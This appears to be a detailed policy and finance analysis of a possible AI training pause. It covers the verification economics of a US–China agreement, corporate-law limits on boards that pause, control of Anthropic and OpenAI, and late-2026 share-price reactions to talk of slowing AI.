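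The game's assumption that a follower wins once it overtakes the leader's frozen models may be too pessimistic. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits through all three years while the follower cheats is still the first to build AI that surpasses experts in every field, at month 39.6, because the follower progresses slowly once it is in front and has nobody to copy. If only reaching that level first mattered, a breakout by the follower would not be decisive.

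The growth of compute is the assumption that governments could do most to change. If compute doubled every three months, the last date would be month 10.9. If it stopped growing, the window would stop shrinking. Gan assumes compute grows at the same rate whatever the parties agree, although companies would have less reason to buy chips if they could not train bigger models. The parties could also agree to limit new chips, but they would need to restrict research as well, because better training methods shorten the window in much the same way.

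Plan A would need such limits because its pause lasts five years. At Gan's growth rate, compute would increase about a thousandfold over those five years. If the two countries were equal and a 12-month lead were decisive, Gan's formula gives a response window of only 16 days by the end of the pause. Monitoring good enough to deter cheating would cost about 13 times what the agreement was worth. These figures extrapolate well beyond the three-year pause the model was built for, and cheaper monitoring would help. Still, they suggest that a five-year pause would have to prevent most new chips from being installed, not just count them.

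### When inspection is itself a threat

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. In their 2020 paper *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring can also make a country less safe, because what inspectors need to see to be sure it is complying may help its rival attack it. If no level of openness is both sufficient and safe, the countries go on arming even though both would prefer a deal.

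Unlike hidden missiles, large data centres can already be found by satellite, so declaring their locations gives an enemy little new information about where to aim. Inspectors can also count chips and measure electricity use without learning much about how a company builds its models.

The work inside data centres is much more sensitive. An inspector who reads training code may learn methods that took a company years to develop. Some data centres are also used for military work. Fudan University notes that in May 2026 the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight technology companies to run AI on its classified networks. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors examine such work. The governments could separate military computers from commercial ones, but inspectors would still need a way to confirm that nobody was training a forbidden model on the military ones.

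A complete stop to training should be easier to verify without revealing secrets than an agreed rate of progress, because checking the rate would require inspectors to know what researchers had achieved. To verify a stop, inspectors need to establish that chips are not training a new model, though they would still need some intrusive checks to rule out further training of existing models.

The loss of secrets through inspection could rule out an agreement in Gan's game. With a 12-month window, an agreement can start only if a unit of monitoring costs less than 47, and the main example assumes a cost of 27. A country would therefore refuse to join if it valued the secrets it lost at more than about three-quarters of the cost of the inspection itself.

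The loss could also shorten the time a follower would need to catch up after a breakout, because it would have learned the leader's methods. Plan A makes research transparent, and an essay from Planned Obsolescence defends that openness as a way to learn which discoveries are dangerous and stop pursuing them. But the leading country would give away more than it received. It might reasonably ask for reliable control of large clusters first, so that a stolen method would be of little use without the chips to exploit it.

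### A missile treaty and the Montreal Protocol

Anthropic has cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify restraint. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each side sent inspectors to watch. Also in 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and nearly every country joined.

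| | INF Treaty | Montreal Protocol | US–China AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties needed | Two | Nearly every country | Two at first, then any country that nears the frontier |
| Ease of checking | Inspectors could count missiles and watch factories | Countries reported production, and scientists could measure the gases in the air | Inspectors can count chips in large data centres but could miss small clusters and research |
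| Cost of compliance | Fairly low, since both sides kept nuclear missiles on submarines and aircraft | Fairly low once manufacturers had substitutes | High, though companies could keep selling existing models |
| Time available to answer a breach | Years | Years | About 12 months in Gan's example, and shrinking |

Like the INF Treaty, an AI pause has the advantage of needing only two parties at the start. Its biggest disadvantage is that countries would have less time to respond to a violation. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019. It could spend five years arguing because it had many other weapons. In Gan's example, a country that took even one year to respond would be too late.

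Cheating on the Montreal Protocol also took years to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. Several years of cheating did limited harm because the ozone layer responds slowly. The episode suggests that China will enforce an environmental agreement at home when outsiders produce good evidence, but it is a weaker guide to how China would treat a technology it considers vital to its security.

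The Protocol also gave countries strong reasons to join. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. The economist Scott Barrett, whose work Gan cites, argues that environmental treaties succeed when their terms make countries want to join and comply without anyone forcing them.

The equivalent for AI would be access to advanced chips, which the United States and its allies largely control. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the two presidents left unresolved in November. Offering to relax those controls could give China a reason to accept inspection. But more chips would help China catch up faster after a breakout, so the United States would have to insist that they stay in monitored data centres.

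## Whether shareholders could stop a listed company from pausing

If the United States and China agreed to a pause, American companies would be legally required to follow it, and shareholders could not lawfully make directors defy it. Shareholders have more influence when a company pauses voluntarily. Those who object can sue the directors, vote them out or sell their shares. A lawsuit or a vote could in principle force the company to resume training, while selling puts pressure on it only through the share price.

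### What directors owe shareholders

Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs what their directors owe shareholders. Directors have a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders instead of for themselves. Microsoft is a Washington State corporation and SpaceX a Texas one, but the laws of those states also give directors wide discretion.

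When a shareholder sues over a business decision, a Delaware court normally applies the business judgment rule. The court presumes that the directors were informed, had no personal stake and honestly believed they were helping the company. Unless the shareholder disproves one of these things, the court asks only whether the decision had some rational business purpose, not whether it was wise.

People who think directors must maximise profit usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919). Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends, although his company had a large surplus, and said he wanted to employ more men and cut the price of cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares and made cars of their own, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court wrote that a business exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders and ordered the company to pay out about $19 million. But it refused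 the brothers' request to stop Ford from building a huge new plant, because judges "are not business experts".

The Delaware decision *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) is a more serious obstacle. The two controlling shareholders of Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, adopted a plan that would have diluted eBay's 28% stake if eBay bought more shares. They defended it as a way to protect the site's culture of public service. The court struck the plan down, holding that directors of a for-profit company could not use such a plan to protect a strategy that openly rejected making money for shareholders.

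Neither court told a company what to make or how quickly to develop it. Ford had to pay out money he was holding back, and Craigslist lost a takeover defence but went on running free advertisements. But both sets of directors hurt their case by saying openly that profit was not their aim.

### How a board could justify a pause

The board of an ordinary company would do better to explain a pause as a way to protect the company's long-term value. A dangerous model could bring lawsuits, drive away customers or provoke harsh regulation, and a bad enough accident could destroy the business. Suppose directors think continuing carries a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves the shares worthless, and that a pause would cost 3% of the company's value. Relative to its value without the danger, the company's expected value is 90% if it continues and 97% × (1 − q) if it pauses, where q is the chance of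 disaster that remains after a pause. Shareholders therefore gain on average from the pause if q is below about 7.2%.

This argument works only if the pause reduces the danger to the company itself. If a rival would soon build the same model and cause the same disaster, pausing alone would cost shareholders 3% and save them very little. Directors could therefore defend a coordinated pause more easily than a lone one. But even if a company paused alone, a court would not review the directors' estimates unless it first found a reason to set aside the business judgment rule.

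Courts have accepted much odder decisions than a pause. In the 1960s the Chicago Cubs were the only major-league baseball team without lights for night games. A shareholder sued, alleging that the team's president refused to install them because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood around the stadium. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) an Illinois court dismissed the case, partly because a declining neighbourhood might eventually hurt the business too. Like a company that pauses, the Cubs were giving up revenue that every competitor was earning.

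Delaware law can also push directors towards caution. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, they have had to make a good-faith effort to monitor the main legal and safety risks of their business. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people, because the board had no system for hearing about food safety. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) applies the same principles to companies that use AI. Directors of a frontier developer could face such a suit if they ignored repeated warnings about a model and carried on.

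A board would be legally vulnerable if it decided carelessly or for the wrong reasons. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the court held directors personally liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting and almost no research. A court would also look closely at a pause if the directors who voted for it owned large stakes in a rival that stood to gain. The board of an ordinary company would repeat Craigslist's mistake on a much larger scale if it announced that stopping would ruin its shareholders but was right for humanity.

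A takeover could also end a pause. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Delaware courts let boards reject offers they honestly consider too low. But a buyer who wanted to restart training could get around this by bidding more than the directors could plausibly say the paused company was worth, unless someone who supported the pause controlled the votes.

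Shareholders who won in court might still not get the company to resume development. Most Delaware companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. A judge could in theory order a company to resume training, but would then have to supervise a research programme. It is easier to imagine an order like the one in *Dodge*, requiring the company to pay shareholders the money it was no longer spending on new models.

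### What changes at a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI have more legal freedom to pause because both are public benefit corporations. Their directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could say openly that they had chosen to pause even though it would cost shareholders money.

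The law does not say how much weight each interest should get. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that directors could give profit a weight of a third, or only a fifth. Their decision stands if they were informed, they had no conflict of interest, and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. The statute therefore permits Anthropic's directors to pause, but they could also give profit most of the weight and never do so.

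Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so members of the public who feared a model could not use this law to stop it. Shareholders in an unlisted company need at least 2% of the shares between them, which was $7.6 billion worth at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, or about 22,500 Anthropic shares at the closing price on 20 November. Going public made Anthropic far easier to sue. But a shareholder who wanted it to pause could sue as easily as one who wanted it to keep going, and both would face the same lenient test.

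OpenAI's rules are stricter. The attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted that safety come first when they approved its restructuring in October 2025. On safety and security, its directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. If they concluded that a training run was too dangerous, the charter would forbid them to weigh the lost profit against the danger. That comes close to a legal duty to pause, but it applies only once the directors have decided for themselves that the run is too dangerous.

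The attorneys general can intervene if OpenAI neglects this duty, but Fried and Reiter think these officials may lack the will, the means or the political influence to do so.

No court has yet tested any of this in a dispute over a large sum of money. The few other public benefit corporations on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

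### Lawsuits over what a company says

A lawful pause can still lead to a lawsuit if the company misleads investors about it. Under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, investors can sue if they lose money because a company knowingly or recklessly made a misleading statement about something important. When an event is uncertain, courts judge its importance by weighing how likely it is against how much it would matter. An indefinite halt at a frontier developer would almost certainly count as important.

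In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate SEC Rule 10b-5(b), although a half-truth can. A company that had secretly stopped training could therefore keep quiet for a time, but it could not tell analysts that its next model was on schedule. It would have to disclose the stop when its regular financial reports or a new share sale required it.

People who buy shares in a public offering have a stronger right to sue, because they do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after it listed. To sue over the delay, a buyer would have to show that the offering documents were misleading when the shares went on sale, and would need to have lost money. The shares rose on the news, so the delay caused buyers no loss.

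Clear warnings to investors also protect a company. OpenAI told its early investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Anthropic's filing describes its public purpose, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, the business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. If Anthropic decided on a long pause, it would need to promptly correct the impression the filing gives.

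The same rules could help enforce a pause. Unlike a voluntary promise to rivals, a listed company's statement to investors that it had stopped training would be backed by securities law. If the company secretly carried on, shareholders who lost money when the truth emerged could sue, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could impose penalties and reward the employee who reported it.

### Who elects the directors

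Shareholders cannot normally order a company to train a model, because directors run the business. They can elect different directors, but at most frontier developers someone else controls enough votes to prevent it:

| Company | Who controls the election of directors | What other shareholders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of the seven; the founders' company has 50.1% of the vote for the other three | Share the remaining 49.9% of that vote |
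| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all of them | Remove up to a third in any year, with two-thirds of the non-Foundation votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | Vote, but not outvote him |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half between them | Vote, but not outvote them if they agree |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, with about 79% in a regulatory filing before the merger with xAI | Vote, but not outvote him |
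| Microsoft | Nobody; ownership is dispersed | Replace the board |
| Amazon | Nobody; Jeff Bezos has less than a tenth | Replace the board |

The figure for Zuckerberg comes from Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. He, Page, Brin and Musk hold shares with extra votes. Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX are therefore controlled companies, in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Other shareholders could not replace Zuckerberg if he decided to pause, or impose a pause he did not want.

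The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no share in the company's profits and choose their own successors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They could not order a pause, but they could appoint four directors who favoured one, and those four could outvote the founders' three.

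The founders hold their voting majority through a single share with no claim on profits. The company warns in its filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). But if most of the seven founders cannot agree how to use their share, for example in a dispute over a pause, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares, so the other shareholders could decide. The share also lapses if the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

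Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares carry no general vote (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The shares that Nvidia, Microsoft and other suppliers bought when Anthropic listed also carry no general vote. These companies have influence through contracts, which govern matters such as when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent.

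At OpenAI, a committee of the Foundation can veto the company's actions on safety and security. It oversees model development and release, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The published terms give it no explicit power to halt a training run, though it could argue that its general power to require precautions includes this. Microsoft owns 27% of the company, slightly more than the Foundation's 26%, but cannot appoint any directors.

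Microsoft and Amazon are the most exposed to shareholder pressure. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the oil company's board because large investors supported its candidates. An activist investor who thought a pause was wasting Microsoft's money could try the same. But changing a board usually takes months, so a pause of a few weeks would be over before shareholders voted.

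Shareholders have so far used their votes on AI mainly to ask for more care. At Meta in 2024, about 17% of votes favoured a request for a report on AI and misinformation. Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes, so that 17% was at least two-fifths of the votes held by everyone else. A similar request at Microsoft won about 21% in 2023, and one about the sources of its training data won about 36% a year later. At Amazon, only about 10% supported a new board committee on AI risks in 2024. All of these proposals were advisory, and none asked a company to slow down. A report costs shareholders almost nothing, so the results are weak evidence of how they would vote on a pause.

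### When formal control gives way

Fried and Reiter study companies that raise money from investors and let people the investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up for a mission. They call these people self-appointed mission guardians, and know of only three companies that gave them power to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's. Critics usually expect guardians to give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may instead go too far, harming both investors and the mission.

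The main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to end sales through its Israeli licensee. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in response, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the right to sell the ice cream permanently. The board's decision had hurt Unilever and led to the opposite of what the board wanted. Unilever later spun off its ice-cream business, and Ben & Jerry's new owner used a term limit to force out the board's chair.

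OpenAI had a similar crisis in November 2023. Its nonprofit board had complete legal control and no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the decision only moments before. When an executive objected that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission.

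The investors had no vote, but they campaigned for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues for a new research team. On 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to join that team unless the board resigned. Many owned stakes that would have lost much of their value if the company collapsed. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, and only one of the directors who had removed him stayed on the board.

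The OpenAI case is the best evidence that a board with full legal power to stop a company may be unable to use it. It is weaker evidence about a pause, because the board had removed a popular chief executive without fully explaining why and had not asked anyone to stop training. Fried and Reiter think safety was at least part of the motive. But Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. According to OpenAI's summary of that review, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development.

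The employees' threat worked because they could do the same work at Microsoft. If one company paused alone, staff who disagreed could again move elsewhere, and Fried and Reiter expect the prospect of losing key engineers to discourage OpenAI's present directors from slowing development. If every important developer paused, voluntarily or by law, employees could still resign but could not keep training frontier models elsewhere. Staff may also side with directors who want to pause. About a tenth of Anthropic's employees signed the July statement asking for ways to pace AI, and the company's chief executive shares that aim.

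Anthropic's lawyers tried to give its investors a less destructive way to object. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) describes a "failsafe" that lets a large majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The exact majority is secret. Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use this power if humanity were in danger, and expect them to use it only against directors who seemed unreasonable. But people who disagree about a pause usually disagree about how great the danger is, so some investors could sincerely think a justified pause was unreasonable.

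The listing seems to have moved much of that power to people inside the company. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust with the help of employees, who hold a special class of voting shares. A pause that the trust's directors wanted would then be most at risk if the founders and staff opposed it together, much as executives and staff joined forces against OpenAI's board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

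### Shareholders who own every rival

Many of the largest shareholders in listed AI companies do not need one company to beat the others, although the objection that shareholders would resist a pause assumes that they want this. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are among the biggest shareholders in Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. They run index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500. When one of these companies loses business to another, the funds lose on one holding and gain on the other.

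Suppose a fund manager owns 8% of every listed AI company. One of them pauses and loses $100 billion in value, of which $70 billion passes to listed rivals. An investor who owned 8% of that company alone would lose $8 billion, but the fund manager loses only 8% of the remaining $30 billion, or $2.4 billion. If the fund manager's holdings total $10 trillion, a disaster that halved their value would cost it $5 trillion. The pause would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by about 0.05 percentage points.

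The calculation is less favourable if the business goes to companies the funds do not own, such as OpenAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek. If the whole $100 billion went to them, the manager would lose $8 billion and the pause would have to reduce the chance of disaster by 0.16 points. A pause by one company might not achieve that, because other companies would rush to take the opportunities a cautious one gave up, as Fried and Reiter observe. Index funds have a much better reason to want all the developers to slow down together.

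Directors of an ordinary company cannot simply adopt the point of view of diversified funds. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder who also owned shares in many other companies argued that Meta's directors should consider harm to his other investments. A Delaware court dismissed the case, holding that directors owe duties to people as shareholders of that company, not as owners of a wider portfolio. Meta's board could still pause to protect Meta's long-term value, but not solely to protect the rest of the stock market.

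The funds have also become reluctant to use their votes this way. The three big managers supported at least some of Engine No. 1's candidates at ExxonMobil in 2021. In the 2024 voting season, Vanguard supported none of the environmental and social proposals at American companies, and BlackRock supported only about 4%. Fund managers compete mainly on low fees, so they have little reason to spend money on a campaign that would help competitors' funds just as much.

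Competition law gives fund managers another reason to stay out of a company's decision on whether to pause. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three firms had used their stakes in rival coal companies to reduce the supply of coal. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in 2025. A fund manager that urged Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to slow down together would risk the same accusation.

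## What a pause would do to share prices and finances

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still sell their shares. If many of them sell when a company announces a pause, the total value of its shares falls, a loss called a market-cap penalty. Investors reacted to news of slower AI development twice in late 2026. In September, chipmakers lost value while several of their biggest customers gained, and in November, Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced a delay.

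### How a share price reaches managers who cannot lose a vote

Mark Zuckerberg controlled Meta's shareholder votes in 2022, when its shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value. They fell partly because investors disliked his spending on virtual reality. That October the investment firm Altimeter Capital published a letter asking him to cut staff and spending. Altimeter could not force him to, but in November he dismissed 11,000 people. In February 2023 he lowered Meta's spending plans and announced a $40 billion share buyback, and the shares rose 23% in a day. Weak advertising sales also gave him reason to save money, so the share price was probably not the only cause of the cuts.

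A low share price affects managers mostly by making it harder to keep staff and raise money. AI companies pay employees partly in shares. A grant of Anthropic shares worth $1 million at the close on 30 November would have been worth about $694,000 at the previous week's low. If one company's shares fall because it has paused, its engineers can get a raise by joining a rival that hasn't.

A company that needs money also has to sell more shares when the price is low. Anthropic could raise $50 billion by selling 470 million shares at its 30 November price, but at the previous week's low it would need to sell 677 million, which would leave existing shareholders owning less of the company. Even very rich companies sometimes want outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. A company that has paused needs less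 money for new models, but it still has to pay for the data centres it has ordered.

Takeovers are a smaller threat. A low share price makes a company cheaper to buy, but nobody can take over Anthropic, Meta or Alphabet without the consent of the people who control the votes. Microsoft has no such protection, but in mid-September its shares were worth about $3.7 trillion, more than any likely buyer could pay.

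### Measuring an investor reaction

A share can fall on the day of an announcement simply because the whole market fell. Economists therefore look at the abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the return they would have expected from the market's movement:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return that day and M is the market's. β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market. α is the share's average return on days when the market is flat, which is close enough to zero to ignore over one day.

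Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei called for pacing, according to Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Nvidia's abnormal return is the part of its return that the market's movement doesn't explain. It depends on β, which measures how much Nvidia normally moves when the market moves by 1%. If β is 1, the abnormal return is −3.4 − (−0.48), or about −2.9%. If β is 2, it is about −2.4%. Nvidia was worth roughly $5.1 trillion, so the abnormal loss was between about $125 billion and $150 billion.

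Nvidia is also large enough to move the index. If it makes up 8% of the S&P 500, its fall caused more than half of the index's 0.48% drop, and the other companies together fell only about 0.2%. Nvidia's abnormal return relative to those companies is about −3.2%, assuming a β of 1.

None of these figures is extraordinary for Nvidia. If its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, its return would differ from the expected return by at least 2.9 points on about one trading day in seven. The case that investors were reacting to talk of a slowdown therefore relies less on Nvidia alone than on how the shares of different kinds of company moved that day.

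### The split between chipmakers and their customers

Companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment mostly fell. Hyperscalers, the companies that own very large cloud data centres, did better, as did Meta, which builds data centres for its own use:

| Company or group | Change on 14 September | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3.4% | Full day |
| AMD | −4% | Full day |
| Micron, Sandisk | About −5% | Full day |
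| ASML | −6% | Full day |
| TSMC | −1.2% | Full day |
| SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% | Full day |
| SpaceX | −2% | Full day |
| Alphabet | Almost +2% | Morning |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | Morning |
| Meta | About +1.4% | Morning |
| Amazon | About −1.6% | Morning |
| S&P 500 technology sector | −1.67% | Full day |
| S&P 500 communication services sector | +2.79% | Full day |

The morning figures come from Roytburg, and those for AMD, Micron, Sandisk, ASML and TSMC from The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Alphabet and Meta make up most of the communication services sector, so their gains probably lasted until the close. Microsoft is in the technology sector along with the chipmakers, so the sector's fall is weak evidence of how Microsoft finished.

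Gil Luria, the D.A. Davidson analyst who doubted that anyone was slowing down, explained the split to Roytburg in terms of cash. If AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google will keep building data centres. If progress slows, they can stop building and earn returns on the ones they already have. He compared this to Amazon's cutback in warehouse construction after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged because it kept using its existing warehouses.

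Suppose a hyperscaler takes in $200 billion of cash a year from its business and spends $150 billion on data centres, leaving $50 billion. If it cuts that spending by a third, the cash left over doubles to $100 billion without any increase in sales. Chipmakers and builders lose $50 billion in revenue.

This explanation works best if everyone slows down, because a hyperscaler that stopped building on its own could lose customers to one that carried on. It also doesn't explain why Amazon's shares fell, since Amazon spends as heavily as the others. They may have fallen because Amazon sells Anthropic so much computing and designs its own chips, but one morning's trading isn't enough to tell.

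Oil also rose above $108 a barrel that day before settling at $105.68, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5%. Traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that Wednesday at 88%, Xinhua reports. Higher rates tend to hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, which could explain some of the chipmakers' losses. But higher rates should have hurt the hyperscalers too, so they do not easily explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions. SoftBank had a separate problem, because Altman had said over the weekend that OpenAI would probably not list its shares until 2027.

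A more serious difficulty is that investors were already moving money out of chipmakers before the weekend, so part of Monday's split may have continued that trend. *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell 8.4% and Meta rose 7.1% over the week to Monday morning. Nvidia lost only a little over 3% that morning, so it must have fallen about 5% before Amodei published his essay. Meta had also made most of its gain by then.

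A share price also reacts only to the part of the news that investors did not expect, and some investors may already have been worrying about a slowdown. 22V Research (2026), a firm that advises investors, reported on 4 September that its clients feared the government might regulate or stop AI development after a large cyberattack.

The share-price reaction also depends on how much Amodei's essay changed investors' estimate of the chance of a real slowdown. If it raised their estimate of the chance of a severe cut in chip buying by 5 percentage points, Nvidia's 2.9% abnormal fall implies that a guaranteed cut would reduce the company's value by 58%. If it raised their estimate by 20 points, the implied loss is about 15%. The fall is therefore consistent with a pause being either disastrous for Nvidia or merely unpleasant.

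Investors had good reason to think a real slowdown unlikely. Altman said that by "pacing" he did not mean stopping, and Tiarsmith notes that no company had changed its development plans. There was no lasting general fall in share prices. Venema (2026) reports in *S&P 500, Nasdaq Outperform in Historically Tough September* that both indexes held up well over the month.

### Anthropic's rise on 30 November

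Anthropic's announcement that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks was a more direct test, because it concerned a listed company's own plans. The shares rose about 7% at the opening, Nolan reports, and finished the day up 15.86%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The S&P 500 gained 0.64%, so the abnormal return was about 15.2% if β is 1. The day's rise added nearly $200 billion to Anthropic's value, based on its market value when it listed.

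It would be a mistake to credit the delay with all of this. The shares had been swinging widely since they began trading:

| Date | Anthropic's share price |
|---|---|
| 18 November | $83 offer price |
| 19 November, first day of trading | Briefly above $111; closed just over $97 |
| 24 November | Fell below $83 for the first time |
| Low for that week | $73.85 |
| 27 November | About $92, up 11% |
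| 30 November, day of the announcement | Closed at $106.45 |
| Reported on 3 December | Record high of $123.18; closed at $119.68 |

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) and *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) describe the first day of trading. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) covers the later fall. The weekly low and the 30 November price come from *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (AiSeek, 2026), and the December prices come from *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026).

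Anthropic's shares jumped 11% on 27 November, one trading day before the announcement. BriefTea's *Anthropic Shares Jump 11% Back Above $83 IPO Price* attributes the jump partly to a broad rally, with the S&P 500 heading for its best week in three years. Economists usually estimate β, a share's sensitivity to market movements, from months of earlier trading, but Anthropic had traded on only six days before the delay. Because its shares were so volatile, a 15% rise is weaker evidence than it would be for Microsoft.

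More than half of the day's rise also came after the opening, although investors could already read Amodei's essay by then. Some may have taken hours to decide what it meant. Others may have been responding to weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reports that Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought them overblown. Investors who believed them would have had a reason to buy shares in a company with such capable models, regardless of any delay. Cryptography was still in the news when the shares reached their December high.

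The delay was too short to cost shareholders much. The AI Futures Project estimates that it would hold back dangerous capabilities by only days. Anthropic could also keep selling its existing models and doing research. A pause of a year or more could cost shareholders much more. Still, according to the Associated Press, Amodei wrote in the same essay that "we would stop" if he and his colleagues came to believe AI could not be built safely. The rise is some evidence that investors will tolerate a chief executive who says this, provided they think he is unlikely to have to stop.

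### Older falls, when investors thought a company was behind

An early example is Alphabet, whose shares fell 7.7%, or about $100 billion, on 8 February 2023. Microsoft had demonstrated a chatbot in its Bing search engine the day before, and an advertisement for Google's rival chatbot, Bard, turned out to contain a mistake about a space telescope. The S&P 500 fell 1.1% that day, so Alphabet's abnormal return was about −6.6%.

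Alphabet had not paused anything in that episode, but its investors feared that a rival would take its customers, as investors would if a company paused alone. They changed their minds quickly, and the shares ended 2023 more than 50% higher than they started it. A company that paused for six months could not reassure its investors in the same way until it resumed.

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost 17% of its value, nearly $600 billion, because a capable and cheap model from DeepSeek made investors wonder whether developers would need so many chips. Its 3.4% fall in September 2026 was much smaller, which suggests that few investors then expected the leading companies to stop training.

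### What Anthropic owes and what it has

Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, gives a better idea of whether it could afford to stop. Mowshowitz read the October version and put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion, out of $141 billion it had raised. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) says the amended version of 10 November listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing.

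Most of that bill is many years away. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months from 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. If it had no revenue, its $131 billion would cover these obligations for more than a year and a half, not counting salaries and other costs.

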